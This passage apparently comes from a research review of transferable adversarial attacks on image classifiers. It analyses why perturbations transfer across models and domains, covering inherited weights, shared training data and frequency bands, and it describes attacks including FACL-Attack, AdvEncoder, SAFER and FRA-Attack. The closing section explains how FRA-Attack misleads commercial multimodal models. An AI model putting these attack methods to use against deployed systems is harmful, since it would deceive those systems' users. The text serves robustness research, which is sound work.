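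On CIFAR-10 images, this similarity fell furthest in layers 1 to 3 of MAE, 7 to 9 of DINO, and 11 and 12 of AugReg. The next table shows how this affected attacks on fine-tuned networks, with error rates in per cent at a budget of 10, averaged over the same ten datasets. The fixed middle-layer attack is an older method that always distorts layer 8.

| Pre-training | Clean images | First-layer pattern of Ban and Dong | Fixed middle-layer attack | Downstream Transfer Attack |
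|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 17.6 | 94.7 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| DINO | 11.7 | 23.0 | 82.5 | 88.1 |
| AugReg | 13.4 | 34.4 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

The first-layer pattern was highly effective against MAE but raised DINO's error rate by only 11 points. Part of that difference may arise because the pattern is universal, while the other two attacks adapt to each image. But when Zheng and colleagues varied only the layer used in their own attack, a shallow layer again worked best against MAE, and a middle layer worked best against DINO and AugReg.

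Neither the early-layer explanation nor the simplest form of the inherited-weights explanation accounts for this. All three networks learned from ImageNet photographs and presumably needed edge detectors. If fine-tuning changes early layers least in all three, as Ban and Dong found for MAE and two ResNets, early layers should have been the best target in all three. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that MAE depends on its shallow features to rebuild a picture step by step, whereas the other methods train a network to group pictures by their deep features. Transfer seems to depend on which features the surrogate has learned to rely on, as well as on how much of them survives fine-tuning.

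The same study varied how much fine-tuning changed the target's pre-trained weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA and AdaptFormer freeze the pre-trained weights and train small added components. With DINO, the error rate under the first-layer pattern was 23.0% after full fine-tuning, 48.7% after LoRA and 56.7% after AdaptFormer. With AugReg, the rates were 34.4%, 45.6% and 47.8%. Because each comparison used the same datasets and starting weights, this is some of the clearest evidence that keeping the original weights helps an attack.

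The effect was less regular for the stronger Downstream Transfer Attack. On SVHN digits, the error rate it caused with DINO rose from 37.1% after full fine-tuning to 78.0% with LoRA and 90.3% with AdaptFormer, although all three classifiers had clean accuracies of 96% to 97%. With AugReg, the error rate fell from 89.9% after full fine-tuning to 81.6% with LoRA and 76.9% with AdaptFormer. Averaged over all datasets and all three networks, the error rate exceeded 93% with each method, so the averages could differ only slightly.

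### Starting from robust weights

Another way to test inheritance is to change only the starting weights. Zhang, Sang and colleagues replaced the standard ImageNet network with an adversarially trained one and fine-tuned it as usual. Average accuracy under attack across their seven datasets rose from 16.71% to 65.07%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 1.34% to 66.10%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. These attacks used each target's own gradients and a very small perturbation budget.

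Zheng and colleagues tested actual transfer, using a different transformer that was adversarially trained on ImageNet. At a perturbation budget of 10, every attack they tried left the error rate below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. Some of those errors would also occur on clean images, so the attacks caused fewer errors than these rates suggest. Starting from pretrained weights can therefore make a target more or less vulnerable to transferred attacks, depending on the weights.

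Adversarial pre-training does not always protect a fine-tuned model. A ResNet-50 adversarially pre-trained on unlabelled ImageNet images was still badly affected after ordinary fine-tuning. A first-layer perturbation made on that network gave an average error rate of 68.9%, compared with 77.8% for the normally pre-trained version. The robust networks differed in design and training, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

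### Copied weights or common training data

A fine-tuned target could share a vulnerability with its surrogate for either of two reasons. It contains a modified copy of the surrogate's weights, and it has indirectly learned from the same photographs.

*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) proposes that each score of a fine-tuned network is roughly a weighted sum of the pre-trained network's scores, which would let perturbations transfer from one to the other. Suppose a bird classifier's score for "finch" equals 0.8 times the ImageNet score for "goldfinch" minus 0.3 times the score for "hen". A perturbation that lowers the goldfinch score by 5 and raises the hen score by 4 then lowers the finch score by 5.2, even though the attacker has never seen the bird classifier. The approximation should be close when fine-tuning retrains only the final layer, because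 both sets of scores are then weighted sums of the same features. It becomes less accurate as the other layers change.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, likewise attribute the success of these attacks to the pre-trained weights staying stable during fine-tuning. But one of their tests suggests that copying the weights may not be necessary for the attacks to work. They trained student networks to imitate ten ImageNet networks on pictures of traffic signs, a process called distillation, and then built traffic-sign classifiers on the students. Patterns made for the pre-trained networks succeeded more than half the time on average. If the students started from random weights, as is common in distillation, they acquired the vulnerability through imitation. However, the students were noticeably less accurate, so some of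 that success may be ordinary error.

Bortsova and colleagues found stronger transfer between pre-trained classifiers on both chest X-rays and eye images, for all eight combinations of attack and network pair that they tried on each. Some of those pairs had different architectures, so the two networks could not have held copies of the same weights. The effect was larger for eye images, where pre-training had also improved accuracy more. Perhaps a target that gains more from ImageNet features is also more affected by their weaknesses.

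*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* makes it possible to measure the effect of common pre-training without common weights. Its 60 detectors combine six architectures, two kinds of pre-training (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated faces. The budget was 8, and an attack succeeded if a detector that had correctly flagged a fake then accepted it as real. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks. CW-EOT optimises the perturbation over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise, so that it does not depend on the exact position of each pixel. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate gained when surrogate and target had a property in common and the other measured properties stayed fixed:

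| Common property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pre-training | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The figures for pre-training are averages over 870 comparisons, and the surrogate and target had different architectures in 750 of them. Copied weights cannot fully explain the CW-EOT result. If common pre-training had helped only in the 120 comparisons with matching architectures, it would have had to add 154 percentage points there to produce the average, which is more than the maximum of 100. Under AutoAttack, the required gain would be 68 points, which is possible.

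All the detectors worked on face images, so the result does not show cross-domain transfer. None of them started from random weights, and each combination was trained only once. The result still broadens the inherited-weights explanation, because networks can apparently acquire similar weaknesses from the same pre-training task even when their inherited weights differ.

### Non-robust features in the data

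Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that non-robust features are properties of the data, and that networks trained independently on the same data learn many of the same ones. This would explain why a perturbation that reverses such a feature for one network also misleads the others.

Their main experiment altered each training image so that a network would mistake it for another class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that a person would call a dog might now carry a faint cat-like pattern and the label "cat". After training on these pictures, a new network classified ordinary ones far better than chance. The visible objects pointed to the wrong labels, so the faint patterns must have contained real information about the classes.

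This account also fits the result that the attack barely affected networks trained from scratch. Training only on food does not favor non-robust features that help to distinguish ImageNet's categories, whereas a fine-tuned network learned those features during pretraining. To test whether common data or copied weights explain the transfer, researchers could train two ImageNet networks from different random weights, fine-tune both on food, and attack the resulting food classifiers with a pattern made on one of the original ImageNet networks. If the pattern harmed both classifiers equally, common data would be a sufficient explanation. If it harmed only the classifier fine-tuned from the network used to make the pattern, copied weights would be essential.

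Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) challenged this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that non-robust features that help networks learn from labels were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by comparing pictures or filling in hidden parts. They concluded that these features are more like shortcuts for one training method than general properties of the data. The findings of Zheng and colleagues are consistent with that view, since their three transformers learned from the same photographs by different methods and had their weakest layers at different depths. But Zheng and colleagues made each perturbation with the network that the target had been fine-tuned from, so their results do not show whether a perturbation made with MAE would also mislead a classifier fine-tuned from DINO.

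## Frequency content of perturbations on different datasets

The frequency explanation requires a frequency band to which both the surrogate and the target are sensitive. This band differs between datasets and also depends on how the target was trained. Researchers long assumed that it was the high band, because perturbations look like fine noise, while others reported that low-frequency perturbations transfer better. Experiments on several datasets show that neither claim holds in general.

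### How researchers find the band

The simplest method is to filter a finished perturbation. Huang, Lin and colleagues did this in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with images 64 pixels wide. They took the Fourier transform of each perturbation, set every frequency outside a chosen band to zero and converted the result back into pixels. They then added the filtered perturbation to the clean image and measured the network's accuracy.

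Suppose the budget is 10 and the perturbation of a row of four pixels is 10, 10, −10, 10. Energy here means the sum of the squared values:

| | Values | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Full perturbation | 10, 10, −10, 10 | 100% |
| Average | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25% |
| Slow part | 10, 0, −10, 0 | 50% |
| Fast part | −5, 5, −5, 5 | 25% |
| Low-pass version (average plus slow part) | 15, 5, −5, 5 | 75% |

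If every pixel of the clean row is 100, adding the low-pass version of the perturbation gives 115, 105, 95, 105, and adding only the high-frequency part gives 95, 105, 95, 105. If the network misclassifies only the low-pass row, the low frequencies cause the error.

In this example, the first pixel changes by 15 after filtering, which is over the budget. Clipping that change to 10 brings back a small fast part of −1.25, 1.25, −1.25, 1.25. Each filtered version also has less energy than the original, so it may fail because it is weaker rather than because a band is missing.

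Another method is to restrict the attack to a frequency band at every step, so that it searches for the best perturbation within that band. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* using the discrete cosine transform, which is similar to the Fourier transform but uses only cosine waves. At each step they removed the unwanted frequencies from the gradient. Their main attack then kept only the sign of each value in the filtered gradient, which turns a smooth wave into abrupt jumps and so reintroduces some high frequencies. They therefore repeated their main measurement with an attack that has no sign step.

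A third method uses no attack at all. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added a single wave to each image:

x̃ = x + r · v · U

Here U is a wave of one frequency and direction, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1. The number v sets its strength, and r is randomly 1 or −1. Repeating this for each frequency and plotting the error rates gives a Fourier heat map, which shows the frequencies the network is sensitive to. Normally trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. But the waves were strong. On CIFAR-10, v was 4, which changes a typical pixel by about 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, over three times the limit of 10 in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*.

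The map also depends on how the wave affects colour. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that waves aligned across the three colour channels did more harm at high frequencies, while randomly flipping the channels did more harm at middle and low frequencies.

### Why a single wave can mislead a network

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to expect sensitivity to particular frequencies. When a filter slides over a wave, the output is the same wave, but stronger or weaker and shifted sideways. For example, the filter −1, 0, 1 turns the repeating row 10, 0, −10, 0 into 0, −20, 0, 20, the same wave at twice the strength. A second layer with the same filter doubles it again, but the filter cancels out a pixel-level checkerboard.

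In a network made only of such layers, the input change with the largest effect is therefore a wave of a single frequency. Real networks also contain non-linear steps and layers that shrink the grid, so the proof applies to them only approximately. Still, it explains how two networks with different filters could have the same weakness if their filters amplify the same frequencies.

One wave with a budget of 10 changed about 40% of predictions across various networks, and one with a budget of 20 changed about 70%. Tsuzuku and Sato also mapped the sensitive frequencies of networks trained on six datasets, including SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These maps nearly allow a comparison of sensitive bands across domains, but the budgets ranged from 10 to 30 depending on the dataset. Because they chose the attacking frequency by querying the target, the attack does not show that a perturbation from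 one domain contains the right frequencies for another.

### CIFAR-10 against ImageNet

Maiya and colleagues measured how strongly a network's highest score responds to each frequency in a perturbation, averaged over many images. The response was strongest towards the high frequencies for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, but at low to middle frequencies for Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet networks. They conclude that the frequency band of adversarial examples depends on the dataset and is not inherently high or low.

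The pattern was the same for VGG-16 as for ResNet-18, the network used in most of the experiments, and for the attack without a sign step. It also remained for networks trained on shrunken ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet images, so image size alone does not explain it.

In another experiment, they trained networks on images from which they had randomly dropped 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum, then tested them on normal images. Accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Evidently the remaining frequencies contained most of the information required to classify CIFAR-10 images, but not ImageNet images.

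Tiny ImageNet is drawn from ImageNet, so the comparison covers only two sources of photographs. Every attack used the gradients of the network it targeted, so the results show where each network is weak but do not test transfer.

Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast by filtering perturbations. When they kept equal numbers of frequencies, high-frequency perturbations did more harm than low-frequency ones on CIFAR-10, but less on Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100's images are the same size as CIFAR-10's and similar in kind, so the labels, as well as the images, may help determine which frequencies do the most harm.

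The frequency content of a perturbation also depends on how the target network was trained. When Huang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images without high frequencies, its accuracy on clean images was still 92%, but a standard attack with a budget of 8 reduced it to 0.05%. The perturbations had shifted to the low frequencies that this network used. They propose that an attack with access to the target's gradients finds whichever bands the target is sensitive to. An attacker without that access can't adjust the perturbation this way, so one made on a surrogate may concentrate its energy in bands the target is less sensitive to.

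*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) plots the spectrum of its perturbations and finds most of their energy in the low frequencies. Such a plot cannot establish which frequency band matters, because some of the energy may have no effect on the target model.

### Transfer between normal and band-limited networks

Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, tested transfer between networks that use different frequency bands. For each of CIFAR-10, SVHN and Small ImageNet, their own set of ten broad ImageNet categories, they trained one network on normal images and others on images with only low or only high frequencies. They then attacked each band-limited network with perturbations made for the normal one, and the normal network with perturbations made for each band-limited one, using a budget of about 8. A filter in front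 of each band-limited network removed the frequencies that network had not been trained on.

The results were similar on all three datasets:

| Surrogate | Target | Result as the filter became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low frequencies only | Transfer weakened |
| Low frequencies only | Normal | Transfer weakened |
| Normal | High frequencies only | Transfer stayed strong |
| High frequencies only | Normal | Transfer weakened |

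Perturbations from the normal network reduced the accuracy of the high-frequency networks to about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on Small ImageNet, almost regardless of the filter's strength. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that low frequencies mostly contain robust features, and that a perturbation must use a wide part of the spectrum to be effective.

The filters may explain some of this. On CIFAR-10, the normal network's perturbations had their energy spread fairly evenly across the spectrum. One of the low-pass filters keeps a square of 12 by 12 frequencies out of 32 by 32, or 14% of them, so it would remove about 86% of an evenly spread perturbation's energy before the network received it. The matching high-pass filter would remove only 14%. The low-frequency networks may therefore have resisted the attack partly because so little of it reached them. Transfer still depends on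 overlap between frequency bands here, but the filter creates the mismatch artificially.

Each transfer test also used only one dataset. The network designs differed across the three datasets, so differences between datasets could come from the designs as well as the images.

The difference between the normal networks is more useful for understanding transfer to digits. Bernhard and colleagues made Fourier heat maps for CIFAR-10 and SVHN with waves of equal strength. The CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while the SVHN network was sensitive to low frequencies and hardly at all to high ones. Consistent with this, filtering the images showed that most of the information that identifies an SVHN digit is in the low frequencies.

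The difference also affected a defence in which Bernhard and colleagues trained networks to give similar outputs for an image and its low-pass filtered version. On SVHN, the best of these networks kept 41% accuracy when attacked through its own gradients, but the same training gave no protection on CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet.

### Why low frequencies seemed to transfer better

A smoothed attack had won a 2018 contest between attacks and defences, and suppressing high frequencies had improved other attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested whether these gains came from the low frequencies themselves or whether any smaller search space would have helped.

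One study restricted a momentum attack on ImageNet networks to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, using the same number of frequencies in each case. In one setting, the low band contained the lowest 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction, about 18% of the total. The undefended target was NASNet, a normally trained network. The defended targets were an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 and four versions of it that first cleaned or altered the image. Most tests used a perturbation budget of 16.

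The low-frequency band always did better than the other three, so its success was not due to a smaller search space. The low-frequency attack also transferred much better than the unrestricted one against defended targets, but not between undefended networks.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the defences reduced vulnerability mainly outside the low-frequency band. An unrestricted attack then wastes much of its perturbation budget on frequencies the defended target resists, while a low-frequency attack uses all of it where the target is still weak. Undefended networks share weaknesses in the other bands too, so restricting an attack to low frequencies doesn't help against them.

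The claim that low frequencies transfer better therefore combines two different comparisons. On ImageNet, low frequencies transfer better than any other single band. But restricting a perturbation to them improves transfer over using the whole spectrum only if the target is defended. Smoothing the generators of Naseer and colleagues had the same mixed effect on ImageNet targets.

The advantage of low frequencies also disappeared on CIFAR-10, even against a defended target. Sharma and colleagues narrowed the attack from all 32 frequencies in each direction to the lowest four. With the target's own gradients, the success rate fell from 54.6% to 26.5%. With another adversarially trained network as the surrogate, it fell from 38.1% to 20.0%. With a normally trained surrogate, it stayed at about 14%, barely above the target's ordinary error rate of 12.9%, so we can't infer much about frequency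 from that comparison.

Most target models in the cross-domain experiments are normally trained. If the ImageNet results carry over to other domains, removing high frequencies from the perturbations should not help attacks on these models, and on some datasets it should make the attacks considerably less effective.

### Smoothing an ImageNet generator on seven datasets

The tables in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* contain an unplanned test of this. Zhang and colleagues ran the older generator of Naseer and colleagues on all seven of their datasets, with and without Gaussian smoothing over three by three pixels. They trained a version of the generator against each of four ImageNet surrogates. The table shows the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN classifiers after the attack, in per cent:

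| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, unsmoothed | CIFAR-10, smoothed | SVHN, unsmoothed | SVHN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 93.78 | – | 96.03 | – |
| VGG-16 | 66.41 | 86.70 | 92.17 | 91.61 |
| VGG-19 | 81.60 | 88.55 | 92.64 | 92.18 |
| ResNet-152 | 66.47 | 85.61 | 88.09 | 90.34 |
| DenseNet-169 | 67.75 | 85.01 | 88.76 | 88.69 |

With VGG-16, smoothing removed about three-quarters of the damage on CIFAR-10 and none on SVHN, where accuracy fell slightly. We would expect this from the heat maps of Bernhard and colleagues. Smoothing removes fine detail from a perturbation, and that detail harms a CIFAR-10 network but barely affects an SVHN network.

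It also shows that the frequencies a surrogate is most sensitive to do not reliably predict the effects of its perturbations. Maiya and colleagues report that ImageNet networks are most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, yet the generators trained against these networks evidently produced enough fine detail to cause most of the damage on CIFAR-10.

The attack did little damage on SVHN, but enough that a smoothing effect as large as the one on CIFAR-10 would have been visible. If smoothing had removed the same share of the damage as on CIFAR-10, SVHN accuracy with VGG-16 would have risen from 92.17% to about 95.0%. Retraining Zhang and colleagues' own generators changed SVHN results by much less, only about 0.3 to 0.4 points. ResNet-152 is a partial exception, because smoothing removed 28% of the damage on SVHN, but that is still far less than the 70% it removed on CIFAR-10.

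The other datasets strengthen the case. The next table averages the accuracy lost, in percentage points, over the four surrogates and, for birds, cars and aircraft, over the three target networks:

| Dataset | Loss, unsmoothed | Loss, smoothed | Share of damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.2 | 7.3 | 69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.7 | 15.9 | 54% |
| Cars | 23.6 | 12.8 | 46% |
| STL-10 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 35% |
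| Aircraft | 32.0 | 21.4 | 33% |
| Birds | 27.3 | 23.3 | 15% |
| SVHN | 5.6 | 5.3 | 5% |

Birds and cars make the cleanest comparison because their classifiers have the same three designs, image size, training method and normalisation, and almost the same number of labels. The unsmoothed attack also did similar damage to both, but smoothing removed three times as much of the damage on cars as on birds, and it removed more on cars with each of the four surrogates. Something about the pictures or the labels must make the car classifiers more sensitive to fine detail in the perturbation.

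Other confounds remain. Smoothing reduces the size of a perturbation as well as its high frequencies, and some targets may be more sensitive to the reduced size. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they smoothed the whole output image or only the perturbation. If they smoothed the image, as Naseer and colleagues did, the attack also blurred the original picture, and the remaining perturbation could still contain high frequencies. But blurring would probably harm a CIFAR-10 classifier more than an SVHN one, which would make the observed difference smaller. A three-pixel window also covers much more of an object in a 32-pixel image than in a 448-pixel one, so comparisons between datasets with different image sizes are less reliable than those between CIFAR-10 and SVHN or between birds and cars.

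### Whether overlapping bands could explain transfer

In its simplest form, the frequency explanation says that the damage depends on how much of the perturbation's energy falls in the target's sensitive band:

overlap = Σ P(f) · S(f)

Here P(f) is the share of the perturbation's energy at frequency f, and S(f) is the target's sensitivity to that frequency. Suppose a perturbation has 30% of its energy in low frequencies and 70% in high ones. A target with a sensitivity of 0.5 to low frequencies and 1 to high frequencies has an overlap of 0.85, while a target with sensitivities of 0.5 and 0 has an overlap of 0.15. Removing the high frequencies reduces the first target's overlap to 0.15 and leaves the second's unchanged. The results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN follow this pattern, both in which dataset is affected more and in how smoothing changes the effect.

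Overlap may help explain which targets a perturbation harms, but it does not explain why the perturbation works at all. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations computed for a normally trained network were spread evenly across frequencies, as Gaussian noise is. Under the overlap formula, the two should do equal damage at equal strength, but adversarial perturbations usually do far more. The formula leaves out how the waves line up with each other and with the image, and that alignment must account for much of the effect.

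No published work appears to have tested the idea across domains. *FACL-Attack* (2024) assumes that the middle band is common to different domains and reports strong transfer from ImageNet, but that success does not show that the targets' sensitive bands overlap. *Frame the adversary* (2026) still describes the relation between an attack's constraint, its frequencies and the structure of the resulting perturbation as "not fully understood yet".

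Researchers could use existing tools to test whether frequency explains the transfer. They could make a heat map for each of the seven targets in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, measure the spectrum of one generator's perturbations on each dataset, and check whether the overlap between the two predicts the loss of accuracy. They could then shift each wave in the perturbations sideways by a random amount, which keeps the energy at every frequency but destroys the pattern. If the scrambled perturbations did nearly as much damage on the unseen domains, frequency would be enough to explain the transfer. If they did no more damage than noise, the target must be responding to the pattern itself.

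## Attacks designed around a chosen frequency band

Some designers start from the frequency explanation and build their attacks around a band that they expect to matter for unseen targets. In *FACL-Attack*, Yang, Jeong and Yoon assume that low and high frequencies vary between domains, while all domains share a middle band. Others have built attacks around high or low frequencies and also report gains.

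### How FACL-Attack treats each band

FACL-Attack uses the generator, VGG-16 surrogate and perturbation budget of 10 from the Beyond ImageNet Attack, and changes only the training. It applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each training image, which is 224 pixels wide. Thresholds of 7 and 112 separate the low, middle and high bands. Wave number k repeats every 448/k pixels along one side of the image, so the middle band covers wavelengths from 64 down to 4 pixels.

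The first addition randomises the outer bands before the generator receives the image:

T(x) = IDCT[ DCT(x + ξ) · M ]

Here ξ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8, and IDCT turns the waves back into pixels. M multiplies each wave in the low and high bands by a random number between 0.99 and 1.01 and leaves the middle band unchanged. This is meant to stop the generator from relying on details that differ between domains. Half of the images in each training batch go through this step.

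The formula separates the bands less than intended. The noise contains all frequencies equally, and M does not remove it from the middle band. The noise is also the larger disturbance. It alters a typical pixel by about 8, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale, while changing every wave in the picture by the full 1% would alter a typical pixel by only about 1.

The second addition is a contrastive loss, which pushes some pairs of responses apart and pulls others together. It splits the clean and altered images into a middle-band version and an outer-band version, and feeds all four to the surrogate. Training then lowers

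L = cos(zₘ, zₘ′) − cos(zₒ, zₒ′)

where zₘ and zₘ′ are the surrogate's responses to the middle bands of the clean and altered images, and zₒ and zₒ′ are its responses to the outer bands. If the two similarities are 0.3 and 0.9, the loss is −0.6. A perturbation that disrupts both equally, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.3, has a loss of 0. This term therefore rewards the generator for disrupting the surrogate through the middle band and penalises it for doing so through the others. The training also keeps the original cosine loss on unfiltered images.

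### Results on unseen domains

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on the bird, car and aircraft classifiers from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, and on seven ImageNet classifiers. The table gives average accuracies in per cent:

| Targets | Clean | Beyond ImageNet Attack | FACL-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (3 networks) | 86.91 | 47.92 | 40.85 |
| Cars (3 networks) | 93.56 | 59.89 | 51.23 |
| Aircraft (3 networks) | 92.07 | 45.38 | 40.08 |
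| ImageNet (7 networks) | 74.17 | 24.86 | 19.66 |

FACL-Attack lowered accuracy more on eight of the nine fine-grained targets. The gain was larger with VGG-19 as the surrogate, where average accuracy on those targets fell from 58.71% to 47.86%. These tests measure transfer across domains, but only to classifiers that probably started from ImageNet weights. The paper has no results for digits, medical images or the CIFAR datasets.

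The ImageNet result fits poorly with the middle-band explanation. The generator learned from ImageNet photographs, so ImageNet targets involve no change of domain, and protecting the attack against such a change should not help. Yet the gain on ImageNet was 5.2 points, about the same as on aircraft.

To measure the contribution of each part, Yang and colleagues trained every version three times. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation between runs:

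| Version | Nine fine-grained targets | Seven ImageNet targets |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond ImageNet Attack, retrained | 49.73 ± 1.18 | 24.20 ± 0.71 |
| With outer-band randomisation | 46.24 ± 0.21 | 20.28 ± 1.25 |
| With contrastive loss | 45.36 ± 0.38 | 20.70 ± 0.61 |
| With both | 44.05 ± 1.25 | 19.66 ± 0.67 |

Randomisation and the contrastive loss each work alone. Adding randomisation to the contrastive loss gained only 1.3 more points on the fine-grained targets, about the size of the variation between runs, so the two may have largely the same effect.

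Yang and colleagues also tried randomising other bands. Average accuracy on the fine-grained targets was 48.17% when they randomised only the middle band, 47.78% for only the high band and 47.24% for all bands, compared with 46.24% for the two outer bands. Their assumption predicts this order, so the results are some evidence for it. But the four results span less than 2 points, and even randomising only the middle band, which the attack is supposed to protect, gave lower accuracy than no randomisation. They suggest that the Gaussian noise may explain this lower accuracy.

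The attack also beat the baseline over a range of thresholds. Yang and colleagues interpret this as support for the middle band, but the same result would also occur if the exact band mattered little.

### Where the middle band came from

The assumption comes from research on a different problem. In *FSDR* (2021), Huang, Guan and colleagues wanted networks trained on synthetic street scenes to work on real photographs. They divided images into 64 bands, removed one group of bands at a time from synthetic training images, and tested the resulting classifiers on ImageNet photographs:

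| Bands removed | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 65.2% |
| 0 | 68.6% |
| 1 | 67.1% |
| 2–3 | 62.3% |
| 4–7 | 62.7% |
| 8–15 | 64.6% |
| 16–31 | 64.9% |
| 32–63 | 67.4% |

A band counted as domain-invariant if removing it lowered accuracy on the photographs, which gives bands 2 to 31. Scaling those limits from 64 bands to 224 pixels gives exactly the thresholds of 7 and 112 in FACL-Attack. However, removing bands 8 to 15 lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, and removing bands 16 to 31 lowered it by only 0.3, so the evidence for most of the "middle band" is very small differences from one pair of datasets.

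The experiment shows which frequencies help a classifier recognise the same objects in synthetic and real pictures. But to transfer, a perturbation needs frequencies that disturb both the surrogate and the target, whether or not they help recognition in both domains. The heat maps for CIFAR-10 and SVHN suggest that sensitive bands differ between datasets.

Choosing the right bands did matter for the original problem. In one test, models trained on video-game scenes had to label every pixel of real street photographs. They scored 33.4 without randomisation, 38.3 with every band randomised and 44.8 with half of the bands preserved. Randomising every band therefore produced about two-fifths of the best gain, and preserving selected bands added the rest. But the training procedure chose which bands to preserve, and they were not necessarily the middle ones.

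### AdvEncoder and high frequencies

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvEncoder, an attack that changes an image's high frequencies. It targets pre-trained encoders, which turn images into lists of features that other people use to build classifiers. Zhou, Hu and colleagues reasoned that because networks are biased towards texture, and texture lies in the high frequencies, changing those frequencies should mislead any classifier built on the encoder.

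A generator produces one universal perturbation, and its loss has three terms. One pushes the encoder's features for the altered image away from those for the clean image. The other two are

−5 · ‖H(x′) − H(x)‖ + ‖x′ − x‖

where H keeps only the high frequencies. If the perturbation has a total size of 1 and lies entirely in the high band, these two terms add up to −4. If it lies entirely in the low band, they add up to 1. Training lowers the loss, so it favours high-frequency changes and makes them larger. Part of the benefit could come from using more of the budget, and a matching loss for low frequencies would be needed to rule this out.

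Zhou and colleagues tested encoders trained by 14 methods, with classifiers for everyday photographs and traffic signs. In most tests the target classifier contained the attacked encoder, so shared weights could explain the transfer from one dataset to another. In a smaller experiment that came closer to testing cross-domain transfer, they made perturbations with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and used them on traffic-sign classifiers built on a separate ImageNet encoder. They report that the attack still worked, but give no noise baseline.

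### SAFER and a mixture of frequencies

*Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFER, an attack that covers both low and high frequencies. SAFER averages the surrogate's gradients over 30 randomly altered copies of an image to find which middle-layer responses matter most for the label, then suppresses them.

Each copy goes through two changes. The first divides the image into 25 blocks and replaces about a tenth of them with blocks from an image from another category, which disturbs the visible content. The second adds a rotated version of the image's frequency spectrum to the original spectrum at 40% strength, which mostly disturbs fine detail.

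With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the average success rate on seven other ImageNet networks was 27.0% for a plain momentum attack, 48.6% with only the block change, 60.8% with only the frequency change and 66.1% with both. An older attack tested in the same paper, which makes its copies by masking random pixels and uses no frequency bands, averaged 59.7%. Most of the gain may therefore come from averaging over altered copies rather than from high frequencies.

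A preliminary test in the paper has the same ambiguity. Luo and colleagues added noise to a square region of the spectrum, starting from the highest frequencies, and the attack improved as they enlarged the square. The largest square covered 64% of the spectrum, so the improvement could come from more randomness as easily as from the importance of high frequencies. All the targets were ImageNet classifiers, so SAFER tests transfer only across models, not across image domains.

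### FRA-Attack and filtered gradients

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), by Yuan, Mao and colleagues, targets multimodal models, which take both images and text. Their FRA-Attack alters a photograph so that a commercial model describes it as if it were a different photograph chosen by the attacker. The surrogates are three versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

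The attack filters two things in opposite directions. It weakens high frequencies in the surrogate's gradient, on the theory that they mostly reflect peculiarities of the surrogate. It multiplies the strength of each wave in the gradient by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. A wave at d = 0.5 keeps 35% of its strength, and one at d = 0.9 keeps 3%. The update then uses only the sign of each accumulated value, which puts some high frequencies back.

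By contrast, the attack uses only high frequencies when it compares the altered photograph with the chosen one. CLIP represents an image as a list of patches, and a high frequency here means that the features change abruptly from one patch to the next, rather than from one pixel to the next. With patches 16 pixels wide, a pattern that alternates between neighbouring patches repeats every 32 pixels. That is a high frequency in this attack but would count as a middle frequency in FACL-Attack.

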